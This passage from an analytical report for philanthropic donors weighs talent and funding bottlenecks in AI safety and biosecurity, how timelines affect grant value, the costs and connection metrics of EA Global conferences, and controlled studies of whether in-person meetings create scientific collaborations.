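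The objections came from people with experience of hiring and teaching. One hiring manager preferred a researcher who had moved into management over a manager with an MBA, because a technical person can learn to manage people, but it is very hard for a manager to learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A mathematician who had tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff said that all of them dropped out. Another commenter suggested that so few organisations train beginners in operations because bad operations can damage the whole organisation, whereas weak research mostly wastes a mentor's time.

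These objections apply more to managers of technical teams than to lobbyists, journalists or event organisers. Programmes have also begun to respond. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme.

Kidd thinks the main constraint is a shortage of training programmes and founders. He reports that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year, while applications from mentors and fellows grow much faster. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since field-building is his job. One critic replied that the field has no trouble growing, because organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can hire a great many people. The critic thinks it lacks people who understand the problem well enough to choose the right work.

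The two also disagreed about whether MATS participants had become better or worse. Kidd pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. The critic answered that these mostly measure skill in machine learning, and that many recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed. Both could be partly right, because a programme can produce better engineers each year without producing more people who can set a research agenda. Teichman's interviewees give the critic some support, since they described research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance) as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

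The shortage also depends on the size of the organisation. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), based on MATS's earlier round of 31 interviews, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted people who could run experiments quickly. Those with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to good communicators and managers as well as experimenters. A donor should therefore ask several organisations of different sizes what they lack before drawing conclusions about the field.

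### When money is the problem

A good proposal can go unfunded because the funder has run out of money or because nobody has had time to assess it. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that together they will soon direct more than $1bn a year. At $1bn, that averages $17m to $33m each. If the new fortunes from AI companies reach the field, more proposals could end up waiting for assessment even as the shortage of money eases.

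One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that once money is plentiful, the field will be short of good people and projects to spend it on, so donors should pay for training programmes now because they take time to set up. This is a good argument for training mentors, managers and founders, but a weaker one for another introductory course if its graduates will join others already waiting for openings.

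### Biosecurity

Biosecurity does not seem to have a published headcount or hiring survey like those for AI safety, so the clues to what it lacks come mostly from what funders and training programmes offer. Coefficient's spring 2026 call for biosecurity proposals covered both technical work and recruitment, so its staff apparently saw room for both. MATS's autumn fellowship also has a biosecurity track. Neither offering shows whether the field is shorter of technical work or of recruits.

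Some open problems in biosecurity are defined well enough that an engineer can start on a better mask or a virus sensor without first working out what the field should be trying to do. This suggests, but does not establish, that a shortage of money for laboratory work limits progress more often than a shortage of ideas does.

The foundation choosing between the pandemic conference and the sewage sensor can collect better evidence in a week. It could call ten people who run laboratories or biosecurity programmes and ask each of them three things:

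- What did you fail to do last year, and what stopped you?
- Which posts have you tried to fill, and how long did it take?
- Whom did you meet too late, or find only by accident?

The foundation should lean towards the sensor if most of the ten people called describe unpaid salaries and missing equipment, and towards the conference if they describe officials they couldn't reach or engineers who had never heard of the problem. Ten calls are a small sample, and people who run laboratories tend to want money for laboratories, so some of the ten should be people who fund or use the research.

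### How long each kind of grant takes to pay off

A bottleneck matters only if someone can relieve it in time. A student recruited by a university group may take years to do useful work. A workshop for working researchers can change what they do within months. A research grant usually falls in between, since the work starts soon but the result comes at the end.

Training can be fairly quick for people who are nearly ready. The summer 2026 MATS fellowship lasted 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows typically continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows in its own programme later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. A commenter on Bergal's essay estimated that the gap between getting involved and doing useful work is often less than a year, even for some university students, and thought it was a real problem mainly for programmes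 aimed at high-school pupils. But an eight-month hiring process like the one described above would nearly double that gap.

The discount for time is the share of a person's future work that falls before the critical date, meaning the date by which the work must be done to make a difference. Let *T* be the number of years until that date, *d* the delay before the person starts useful work, and *L* the number of years they will then spend in the field. If they produce the same amount every year,

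share in time = (*T* − *d*) ÷ *L*

The share is zero if the delay is longer than the time left, and it can't be more than 1. The delays and career lengths below are illustrative.

| Spending | *d* | *L* | Work in time if *T* = 3 | Work in time if *T* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group recruits one student | 2 years | 30 years | 1 year (3%) | 13 years (43%) |
| Workshop recruits one working scientist | 6 months | 20 years | 2.5 years (13%) | 14.5 years (73%) |
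| Research grant pays one scientist for two years | 3 months | 2 years | 2 years (100%) | 2 years (100%) |

The student provides six and a half times as much work as the grant if the critical date is 15 years away, but half as much if it is three years away. Changing the date therefore changes the ratio 13-fold. This comparison leaves out what each option costs and whether the student would have joined anyway.

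When time is short, small differences in the delay also matter a great deal. A student who becomes useful after one year provides two years of work before a date three years away, as much as the research grant, while one who needs three years provides none. The research also has to finish early enough for someone to use the result. If the scientist finishes the sensor after 27 months, health agencies have nine months to adopt it before the three-year date.

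A near critical date also narrows the 40-fold gap between recruiting a researcher for 20 years and bringing her in six months early. If only three years remain and the recruit starts after six months, recruiting her gains 2.5 years of useful work and bringing her in early still gains half a year, so the ratio falls to five. A workshop that stops two groups already in the field from duplicating a six-month project saves half a year of work whether the critical date is 3 or 15 years away.

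### Which date to use

Forecasts available to donors for the arrival of advanced AI range from the early 2030s to 2050. Open Philanthropy wrote in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. These forecasts are not directly comparable because they define advanced AI differently, and the institute's definition is demanding.

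The critical date for a grant may be earlier than any of these, because safety research has to be finished before developers make the decisions it is meant to influence.

A donor who is unsure of the date can average over the possibilities. If 3 and 15 years are equally likely, the student provides 7 years of timely work on average, compared with 2 for the research grant. Nearly all of the 7 come from the 15-year case, so the average favours the student even though the grant does better if time is short. A plain average also assumes that a year of work is worth the same in both cases. If the date is near, the field will have done much less work by then, so each additional year could matter more.

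Biosecurity work has no single deadline, because a pandemic could start in any year and another could follow it. Work done ten years from now would still protect people from later pandemics. A biosecurity donor can therefore give more weight to supporting students than someone who thinks AI safety has three years left, unless the donor's main fear is that AI will soon help people make pathogens.

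### If AI does the research

In the comments on Bergal's essay, the sharpest disagreement about timing was over people who are only now entering AI safety. One commenter, who expected AI to match the best human experts in 2028, guessed that about half of the people who start serious work in the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. On that view, funders should already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment.

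Replies raised two objections. One was that most of the good done by people in AI safety comes from work other than research, such as helping others understand the situation or building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The other was that newcomers don't need five years of experience, because able people are already using AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The original commenter agreed that five years was unnecessary and that the worry applied much less to policy and communications, but still expected that someone without much background in AI safety, whose job was to manage a group of AI agents, would soon be replaced by another agent.

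The underlying disagreement is about how productive a beginner will be just before the critical date, and in the three-year example this determines which grant produces more. Suppose AI tools triple what a researcher can do in the third year. A student who starts work at the beginning of that year then does three ordinary years' worth of research, while a two-year research grant that ends before the tools improve produces about two. If there is a 50% chance that AI has made the student's research worthless by then, the student's expected output falls to 1.5 years, and the research grant is ahead again.

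Some early evidence comes from Teichman's interviews in late 2025, in which managers said that experienced engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with judgement about what to work on. The tools have improved since, so the change may come sooner. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, describes coding agents as lowering the engineering barrier for newcomers. Both can be true, because as experiments become easier to run, knowing which ones to run becomes a larger part of the job.

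For community building, this weakens the case for training many people to carry out other people's experiments and strengthens the case for bringing in experienced scientists, managers and people who can work with governments. Small meetings where senior researchers decide what to study could also become more valuable, since each decision would direct more work.

Automation's effect on research grants depends on the project. It lets the same money buy more experiments, which makes a good project worth more. It also gives donors a reason to wait, because a project that costs $500,000 today might cost a tenth of that in three years. Waiting makes sense only if the result will still be useful then. Research on how to check the work of AI systems has to come before people rely on those systems, so a donor who thinks it worth doing should fund it now. If donors can buy research directly by paying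 for computing power, the shortage of people that the multiplier argument relies on also becomes less important.

Physical work will probably change more slowly. An AI system may soon be able to write the sewage sensor's software in an afternoon, but someone still has to install the device and test it through a winter of real infections. A foundation that waits for cheaper research would save little on installation and testing, and would start the trial a year or two later.

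## What a conference costs and how its results are counted

With its $500,000, the foundation could bring about 200 people to its pandemic conference, or nearly 600, depending on the venue and which costs it counts. Both numbers come from EA Global, the best-documented conference series in this community. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chooses EA Global's attendees by application. It also supports the local organisers who run the EAGx conferences.

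### Cost per attendee

EA Global conferences in 2022 and 2023 cost $2m to $3.6m each, or about $1,500 to $2,500 per person, according to *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023). These figures leave out CEA's salaries, software and offices, which would add about 25%. CEA has since cut the cost substantially.

| | Gross cost per attendee | Net cost per attendee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 average | about $2,000 | about $1,900 |
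| 2024 average | about $1,600 | about $1,300 |
| London 2025 | – | about $850 |

The gross cost of a conference is what the organisers spend, and the net cost is that amount minus what attendees pay for tickets or donate. In 2023 CEA was considering changes that might raise its ticket price from $200 to $500 and lower its cost per place from $1,500 to $1,000. That would cut the gross cost per place by a third and the net cost by more than 60%. Attendees' contributions rose from about $282,000 in 2023 to $675,000 in 2024, when they covered 16% of costs.

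Comparing $2,000 in 2023 with $850 in 2025 exaggerates the saving, because the first figure is gross and the second is net. The net cost still fell by more than half. Part of the last drop came from holding the conference in London, which is cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area, where the 2024 conference cost about $1,900 per attendee. The London conference's size also lowered the cost per attendee. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports 1,596 attendees, the most at any EA Global.

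The net figure is the size of the grant the organisers need. The gross figure is closer to what the event costs everyone, and the difference matters when the same donors fund both the conference and the organisations that send people to it. If a grant-funded research nonprofit buys its staff $500 tickets, donors still pay the $500. A commenter on CEA's 2023 figures made a similar point about moving to a cheaper city. If 300 more people had to travel, at $1,000 each, their employers would pay $300,000 that would not appear in the conference budget.

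*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three EA Globals in 2025 cost the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) less per attendee than the year before, and that the number of different people who attended rose by 28%. CEA's *Upcoming conferences* lists San Francisco in February 2026 and London in May, but CEA does not seem to have published what either cost.

### Why large venues are dear

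Few buildings can hold 1,500 people and also have the side rooms and open space that a networking event needs. CEA knew of four in the Bay Area that it considered workable. Most such venues require organizers to use their caterer and set a minimum spend. For the 2023 Boston conference the minimum was $540,000, and CEA expected to spend slightly more than that on three meals and a few snacks. Serving every meal would have cost about $1m. Audiovisual companies charged $1,000 to rent one laptop for a week and about $1,000 a day for each technician.

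CEA explains this partly by the fact that large venues cost a lot to run and often stand empty. It also suspects that venues keep the hire price low and recover the money through catering. A customer who has already chosen a building may feel it is too late to change when the catering quote arrives, so CEA asks for both prices at the start.

Food was the easiest cost to cut. CEA returned to the same Boston venue in 2024 and spent over $260,000 less on food and drink, mainly by dropping two dinners and reducing the snacks. It saved another $55,000 by using one fewer stage. In London it cut the venue and catering bill from $1.7m to $800,000. Attendees across the three conferences in 2024 were slightly more willing to recommend them than in 2023, though they made slightly fewer connections on average. CEA had already tried dropping dinner in the Bay Area and found that people booked about as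 many meetings as before.

Conferences of 200 to 600 people have more venues to choose from, including universities. In-person EAGx events cost $300 to $900 per person in 2023, and an average of about $580 net in 2024. One commenter knew the accounts of a yearly event for over 1,000 people at Harvard, which cost far less than EA Global because a Harvard group was formally one of the organisers and paid the internal rate. The foundation could ask whether a university would host its pandemic conference on those terms. (A funder can also buy a building, as the purchase of Wytham Abbey near Oxford showed, but that brings other costs.)

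Booking a venue late makes a conference more expensive. The organisers of EAGxNYC, held in Manhattan in August 2023, considered more than 150 venues over two and a half months, but few were free at such short notice. The cheapest one left was a conference centre so upmarket that some attendees were concerned about the expense. Malone, Kaleem and colleagues (2023) also report in *EAGxNYC 2023* that the venue charged per person for both space and food, while registrations changed by more than 5% in the last two days. The organisers overestimated attendance and paid for people who didn't come.

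### Counting connections

CEA measures a conference's results mainly by counting *connections*. A connection is someone an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour after the conference but wouldn't have asked before, whether they met there or already knew each other. CEA asks attendees how many connections they made and multiplies the average by the number of attendees. The 2,870 people who attended EA Global in 2024 made over 27,000 connections, or between nine and ten each.

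CEA accepts that the total is probably too high, because people who take a more active part in a conference make more connections and are more likely to fill in the survey. It checked for this bias after EA Global London in 2021, when 74% of in-person attendees replied, and found that people who answered promptly reported no more connections than those who answered only after an offer of free books. This doesn't rule out a difference between people who replied and those who never did, and many surveys have much lower response rates. At EAGxCDMX in Mexico City in 2025, 60 of 182 attendees answered.

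The method also counts most pairs twice. If a virologist and an engineer each name the other, the total rises by two. CEA's practice makes sense if the aim is to add up the benefit to each person, but 27,000 connections could mean only half as many new relationships.

A more basic problem is that every connection counts the same. Two students who would ask each other for an introduction add as much to the total as a health minister and the head of a vaccine laboratory. One frequent attendee thought that doubling the number of junior people would mostly add connections among juniors, while senior people would spend longer finding a useful conversation. CEA has tried to address this by also asking about "impactful" connections, which might speed up someone's path to doing good, for example through a job or a collaboration. Attendees put about 11,500 of the 2024 connections in this group, but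 they were guessing, since few people know within days which conversations will matter.

### From cost per attendee to cost per connection

About 510 people registered for EAGxNYC, and they reported an average of 10.8 connections each, or about 5,400 in all. The organisers didn't publish a budget, but CEA put the cost at the high end of its range for EAGx events, which was $900 per person.

| Method | Calculation | Cost per connection |
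|---|---|---|
| As reported | $900 ÷ 10.8 | $83 |
| With 25% added for CEA's staff and other indirect costs | $1,125 ÷ 10.8 | $104 |
| The same, counting each pair once | $1,125 ÷ 5.4 | $208 |

The last row assumes that every connection was mutual, so the true cost per new relationship lies between $104 and $208. *EAGxNYC Retrospective* (2023), the organisers' longer account, gives 6,954 connections on the conference app, or 13.4 per person, which would lower the first row to $67. The app counts a connection when two people link their profiles, which is a looser standard than the survey's definition.

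Organisers make these choices differently, so a donor can't rank conferences by their published figures alone. *What has EAGxLatAm 2023 taught us* reports $225 per connection, where the usual method would have given about $112, because the organisers halved their count of connections to avoid counting pairs twice. This makes the conference look worse beside New York. The Mexico City organisers went back to the usual method in 2025 and reported about $70, even though that figure included their own pay and the 2023 figure did not. In *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective*, Bridget and Tom give a cost per attendee that leaves out travel support, the largest item in the Mexico City budget.

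### The CEA events study

*Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (Ollie Base, 2023) is the most careful attempt to compare kinds of event. Base ran the CEA programme that supported both EAGx conferences and smaller retreats, and wanted to know which did more good per dollar. He compared five EAGx conferences from the second half of 2022, which had 3,568 attendees in total, with seven retreats, which had 129. Six of the retreats were for group organisers or community builders, and the seventh was a policy summit on wild animal welfare.

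In February and March 2023, three to eight months after the events, about 500 attendees answered a survey. Base used three measures of results. The first two were connections and impactful connections. For the third he read every written answer about what the person had got out of the event, and gave it points:

- 50 for starting a project in a cause area that effective altruists work on
- 20 for a job, an internship or a full-time grant at an organisation in the movement
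- 10 for moving one's focus to such a cause area
- 5 for meeting someone with whom the person intends to work on a project
- 1 for meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously

Base then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought it was that the same thing would have happened without the event. He also asked the organisers what they would have done without CEA's support. From their answers, he estimated that 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have existed without that support, and he reduced all three measures by these percentages.

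| | EAGx conferences | Retreats | Advantage of EAGx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attendee, including staff time | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 times |
| Connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 | |
| Cost per extra connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 times |
| Cost per extra impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 times |
| Cost per extra impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 times |

Attendees reported similar benefits from both kinds of event, and the conferences cost a little over half as much per person. Base's weighted average of the three measures favoured the conferences by a factor of 1.8, almost exactly the ratio of the costs. On his scale a job is worth 20 points, so at $1,219 a point the conferences spent about $24,000 for the equivalent of one additional job.

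Base was about 75% confident that EAGx conferences were more cost-effective than the retreats, and thought the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3. He had doubts about the survey, because most attendees hadn't answered it and those who did had written little. He also had doubts about the scoring, which he had devised himself and might have applied differently on another day. The conferences' advantage fell from 1.8 to 1.5 if he treated all the events as equally likely to happen without CEA's support. The retreats had scored worse on this measure partly because they could have applied to other funders, which is a reason for CEA to fund them less but little evidence of how good they are.

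When a commenter asked about a flatter scale, Base reduced every score above 5 to 5, which changed 18 answers, all from people who had been to conferences. The cost per point became $1,639 for the conferences and $1,724 for the retreats, so nearly all of the conferences' advantage on that measure had come from 18 people who reported things like a new job. Base still thought such outcomes deserved a lot of weight because they are what the events are for, and that seems right. But only about a tenth of the survey answers, roughly 50, came from retreats. Even if retreats produced jobs and projects just as often, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the 18 came from one. Retreats may lead to fewer big successes, or the study may have surveyed too few people to find them.

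The averages may also include an online conference, EAGxVirtual. Base names only five in-person conferences, but his text gives results for EAGxVirtual too. In-person attendees reported about 7.8 connections and online attendees about 3.7. Averaging five events at 7.8 with one at 3.7 gives the overall figure of 7.1. If the 3,568 attendees also include people who attended online, at $50 to $80 each, the in-person conferences cost more than $880 per person and their advantage over the retreats was smaller.

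The online conference EAGxVirtual was by far the cheapest source of every kind of result. Its attendees reported less than half as much benefit as those at other conferences, but it cost about a tenth as much per person. Counting attendees' time as well as money makes its advantage much smaller. One commenter had hosted 75 people online for $200 but didn't know anyone who thought the online format was any good.

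### Large conferences and small workshops

The study covered expensive retreats. The organiser of four weekend retreats in the Netherlands replied that the most expensive of the first three had cost €260 per person, excluding staff time, and that attendees at all four had made an average of 4.6 connections. That is around €57 per connection, well below the conferences' figure even with a generous allowance for staff time. These retreats were short, and most people could arrive by train. A small event in a cheap building can compete with a conference on cost, and Base agreed that one lesson was to keep retreats cheap.

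Other commenters objected to the measure itself. One had been to about five EA Global or EAGx conferences and said that after six months he would ask almost nobody from them for a favour, whereas he still considered nearly everyone from a single retreat ten years earlier a friend. His experience doesn't fit the survey well, since attendees reported about as many connections months later as they had at the time. But the survey stopped at eight months, and it counted anyone an attendee would ask for a favour, regardless of the favour's size. The head of one organisation said he would skip every conference to attend a summit for people in his own line of work, because he already knew plenty of people but lacked time with the few who mattered most to his job. Base replied that experienced people like him were not the main audience for community-building events.

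Base restricts his conclusion in the same way. He still expects small meetings to be better for agreeing on a set of goals or building trust between a few prominent people, and he advises against judging those meetings by the number of new connections. For example, 20 laboratory heads who already know each other may spend two days agreeing on how to share data about a new virus and make no new connections.

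CEA runs one invitation-only meeting of this type, the Summit on Existential Security, for people who make decisions, do research or give money in the field. It had 213 attendees in 2024. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, holds a series of more specialised technical workshops on alignment for invited researchers and puts recordings of talks online. A donor can judge the speakers by watching the talks, which isn't possible from a count of connections. The recordings don't show what it cost to bring a professor there, or whether she changed her research afterwards. EA Global, by contrast, publishes attendance, costs, connections, scores and a few anonymous success stories, but little that would let an outsider judge the quality of the conversations.

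The foundation's choice depends largely on how many people it needs to bring together. Suppose it could hold a workshop for 60 people at $2,500 each, with seven connections per person, or a conference for 500 at $1,000 each, with ten. Each connection would cost about $357 at the workshop and $100 at the conference, so the workshop's connections would have to be about three and a half times as valuable on average to justify the cost. That is easy to believe if the field has 60 key people and the other 440 places would go to students with a general interest in pandemics. It seems less likely if the foundation wants to find engineers whom nobody in the field has met, because it can't invite people it hasn't heard of.

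### High scores and small effects

Organisers also ask attendees how likely they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. EA Global London 2025 averaged 9.07 from 523 responses, the highest score for any EA Global. EAGxLatAm 2023 scored 9.08, Mexico City 8.97 and New York 8.94. The four scores differed by at most 0.14 points, although the conferences varied widely in size, price and audience.

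A score that hardly changes between events is little help in judging which one did more. At EA Global London in 2021, people who came in person made 10.2 connections each, and people who joined online made 2.4, about a quarter as many. Their scores differed by only one point out of ten, at 9.1 and 8.1.

The reason is that people recommend things they enjoy, and a conference can be enjoyable without changing anyone's plans. A biologist who already works on pandemic prevention might spend three days with friends, hear two good talks and give the event a 10, then go back to the same work as before. Base gave zero points to answers such as "I met a like-minded EA", because nothing had yet come of the meeting. The three best stories from each event accounted for between 20% and 55% of its points. He acknowledges that this is partly because his scale gives a new project 50 times as many points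 as a bit of inspiration. If results really are that concentrated, average satisfaction will barely reflect them.

CEA looks for later effects by sending another survey three or four months after each conference, and 5–10% of attendees reply. After the 2024 Bay Area conference on catastrophic risks, a law professor reported working on an AI liability bill with a state legislator they had met there. That work could be worth more than everything else that came out of the conference, or the bill could die in committee. Stories like this show that conferences can lead to such work, but too few people reply to tell how often they do.

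CEA's newest measure counts people who hold a job it regards as high-impact and who took part in one of its programmes in the previous three years. Using LinkedIn, Li and colleagues counted about 2,250 such people in 2024 and 2,700 in 2025. About 30% of the increase came from people who already held such jobs when they first took part, and CEA says it isn't claiming to have caused the others to take theirs. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, write that it still needs better evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness. CEA spent $21.8m on its operations in 2025.

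Satisfaction scores can also understate a conference's value. One commenter on Base's study pointed out that a conference might persuade someone to give up a cause or a type of job they were attached to and take up something more valuable. That person may not feel the event did much for them, and might give it a 7.

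## What controlled studies of meetings show

The surveys of attendees lack a comparison group of similar people who didn't meet. Economists and management scholars have had such groups for academic conferences, once because a hurricane cancelled the meeting and once because they assigned scientists to rooms at random. The researchers mostly counted joint papers, grant applications and citations.

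### The conference that Hurricane Isaac stopped

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Nearly 3,000 people present papers at the meeting in a normal year. The association had already published the programme, so anyone can look up who would have been there.

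Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the programme to look for lost collaborations. They compared the people listed for 2012 with those listed for 2009 to 2011, then subtracted the change over the same years at a similar conference in the Midwest, which went ahead every time. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole discipline. The data cover 17,467 academics. The outcome was whether a person later wrote a paper with someone else on the same programme, excluding teams who were already presenting a paper together.

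On average, 15.6% of participants did so during the study period. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome for people on the 2012 programme | Effect of the cancellation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote with another participant | −2.4 points | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| Wrote with a participant from a different institution | −2.2 points | −3.8 to −0.6 |
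| Wrote with a participant from their own institution | −0.9 points | −2.1 to +0.4 |
| Wrote with a participant working on the same theme | −2.5 points | −3.8 to −1.1 |
| Published papers per person | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| New co-authors per person, from anywhere | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.06 |

A simpler measure is the number of missing pairs of collaborators. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the researchers expected 624 pairs and found 548, a shortfall of 76, or one for every 55 people on the programme.

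The last two results in the table may matter most to a donor. People who missed the conference seem to have found other co-authors and published about as much as they would have if they had attended. The evidence for this is weak, though. They published about 0.024 fewer papers each with other participants, and the interval for all papers includes both a loss of that size and no loss.

The storm may have done more harm to the quality of the work. When two people from the 2012 programme published together, their article appeared on average five places lower in a ranking of 149 journals, with an interval of about 0.5 to 9.5 places. Such articles were also nine percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals.

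One weakness is that the storm cancelled only one meeting. The intervals are calculated as if each academic were a separate piece of evidence, so they don't account for anything else unusual about the people who signed up in 2012. One possible influence was a campaign to boycott the meeting because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages. Campos and colleagues found that very few of the campaign's supporters had registered, and they found no sign that supporters went to the Midwest conference instead. Participants' earlier publication records also looked mostly normal. Some co-authors listed on the programme had never planned to travel, and including them probably makes the effect look smaller than it was.

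Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to study 29,142 conference papers. Presenting a paper at the meeting made it five percentage points more likely to be cited within four years. A citation shows that somebody noticed the paper, which can happen even if the conference didn't improve the research or change what anyone worked on next.

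### Ninety minutes in the same room

In the same year, Harvard Medical School offered researchers $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues persuaded the school to turn part of the application process into an experiment, which they reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). Everyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events, and 402 people took part. They were randomly assigned to one of four rooms, with 28 to 43 people in each. For 90 minutes they took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking around to look at the others. Afterwards, all 402 received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details.

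Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together a few weeks later, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, a 75% higher rate. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so at the different-room rate.

The estimated effect rests on eight additional pairs, so it is very uncertain. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but this fits poorly with its main table, where the basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level and the standard error implies an interval from roughly −10% to +160%. The experiment makes it likely that sharing a room helped, but provides little evidence of how much.

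Each of the eight additional pairs shared a clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared an area, compared with about three expected from the rate across rooms. The other eight pairs came from different areas, which matches the number expected. The organisers had hoped to bring together imaging experts and clinicians, but there was no sign that sharing a room helped those pairs in particular.

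Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers scored applications from scientists who had been in the same room no higher than the rest. They do not say whether such an event is worth an evening that the scientists could have spent on research.

### The same scientists six years later

A joint application is only the start of a collaboration. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) counted what 306 participants in the Harvard experiment published from 2013 to 2018. These participants had worn electronic badges at the event, which recorded when two people stood face to face for at least a minute.

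A conversation led to 1.2 more joint papers when two people's fields partly overlapped, and to about one fewer when they were in the same field. People from the same field who had talked also cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues attribute to competition. They had expected this pattern, reasoning that people need some common ground to understand each other, but that those with everything in common have little to offer each other and may be rivals.

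That is a sensible theory, but a donor shouldn't rely on the figure of 1.2. Only 1.9% of the 15,817 pairs, or about 300, had partly overlapping fields. If they were spread evenly, about 80 of them shared a room. The average pair in the study wrote 0.03 papers together in six years, so a gain of 1.2 papers is about 40 times the average. A few prolific pairs could account for it.

Across all pairs, the correlation between sharing a room and the number of joint papers was effectively zero (−0.004). Joint papers were so rare and unevenly spread that a 75% increase could have gone unnoticed. Still, the additional grant applications did not visibly increase the number of papers overall.

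### Gordon conferences and week-long workshops

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series in the natural sciences. They sampled over 1,200 attendees of 15 conferences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*. In an early version of the study, they matched attendees with similar scientists who hadn't gone. In the published version, they combined difference-in-differences with instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects who attends but doesn't otherwise affect who collaborates. Attendees who had never worked with anyone else at the conference became more likely to collaborate with other attendees.

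Comparing conference attendees with scientists who have similar records gives weaker evidence than a cancellation or a random draw. Scientists decide whether to apply to a conference, and those looking for new collaborators have more reason to go. Matching on records can't fully remove that difference.

The least encouraging result comes from a trial of longer, more intensive events. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* describes week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical researchers in the United States. Participants liked the labs and formed teams across disciplines within the week. But the labs had no detectable effect on the trial's two main outcomes, readiness to collaborate and the size of collaboration networks. Participants did report submitting more grant proposals than the control group. The researchers point out that participants were keen to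 collaborate from the start, which left little room for improvement. They also suspect that teams spread across the country need dedicated funding to last. The Scialog conferences offer grants to teams that form at the meeting.

A workshop can also help people without introducing them to collaborators. According to Campos and colleagues, an earlier randomised trial found that CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, increased participants' publications and success in winning grants. CeMENT is closer to the training programmes that funders of catastrophic risk work support than to a large conference.

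### Why meeting helps, and whom it helps most

*Search cost*, the time and effort it takes to find a possible collaborator and judge whether they are suitable, would explain most of these results. A virologist who needs an engineer can find hundreds of names online, but she can't easily find out who has a free year, has the right equipment, is bored with their present project or would be pleasant to work with. Ten minutes of conversation can answer several of these questions or rule somebody out.

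The Harvard experiment supports this explanation because the participants could easily find each other's names. They all worked for one university and its hospitals, could search an online directory of colleagues, and had the booklet. If sharing a room still made a difference, the conversation must have supplied something the booklet lacked, which might have been trust or enthusiasm as well as information.

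Campos and colleagues found no sign that a conference helps people who already work together by giving them a rare chance to talk in person. If it did, the cancellation should have done more harm to papers on the 2012 programme that had two authors due to attend than to papers with only one, but they found no such difference. They did find that a conference that went ahead made people's co-authors less likely to be each other's co-authors, which means it helped people work with someone from outside their usual circle.

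People gained most from meetings when they shared a subject but had no existing connection. In political science, the clearest losses were between people at different institutions who worked on the same theme. At the Gordon conferences, the gains went to people with no earlier collaborators there. The one exception is Harvard, where joint papers within the same field fell years later.

The foundation's pandemic conference is meant to connect biologists, engineers and officials, but these studies offer the least support for connections between such distant fields. The organisers can make connections more likely by inviting people who share a problem. An expert on air filtration, a hospital engineer and an official who writes building codes have different training, but all need to know how to clean the air in a ward. The organisers could also copy the Harvard poster session, which needs little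 more than some boards and a seating plan. Unstructured mingling may not be enough at a short event. Everyone who attended on the same evening at Harvard shared a 15-minute break with refreshments, but Boudreau and colleagues found no significant effect from attending on the same evening.

A longer meeting may need less planning. Campos and colleagues found no sign that being in the same session made people more likely to work together, although a shared theme mattered a great deal. The political science meeting lasts four days, which probably gives people with similar interests enough time to find each other.

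### Meeting online

Holding a conference online saves most of the money. The best-known experiment on what it might lose is by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, published in *Nature* in 2022. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company with sites in five countries and paired them at random. Each pair met either face to face or by video call to think of new products and then choose one idea to submit.

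The pairs who met in person came up with more ideas, and more creative ones, than the pairs on video calls. They were no better at choosing between their ideas, and Scientific American reports that the two groups' final ideas did not differ in quality. Brucks and Levav think that people on a video call concentrate on the screen, and that this narrows their thinking. Brucks told Medical Xpress (2022) that she suggests turning the camera off while generating ideas so people can walk around.

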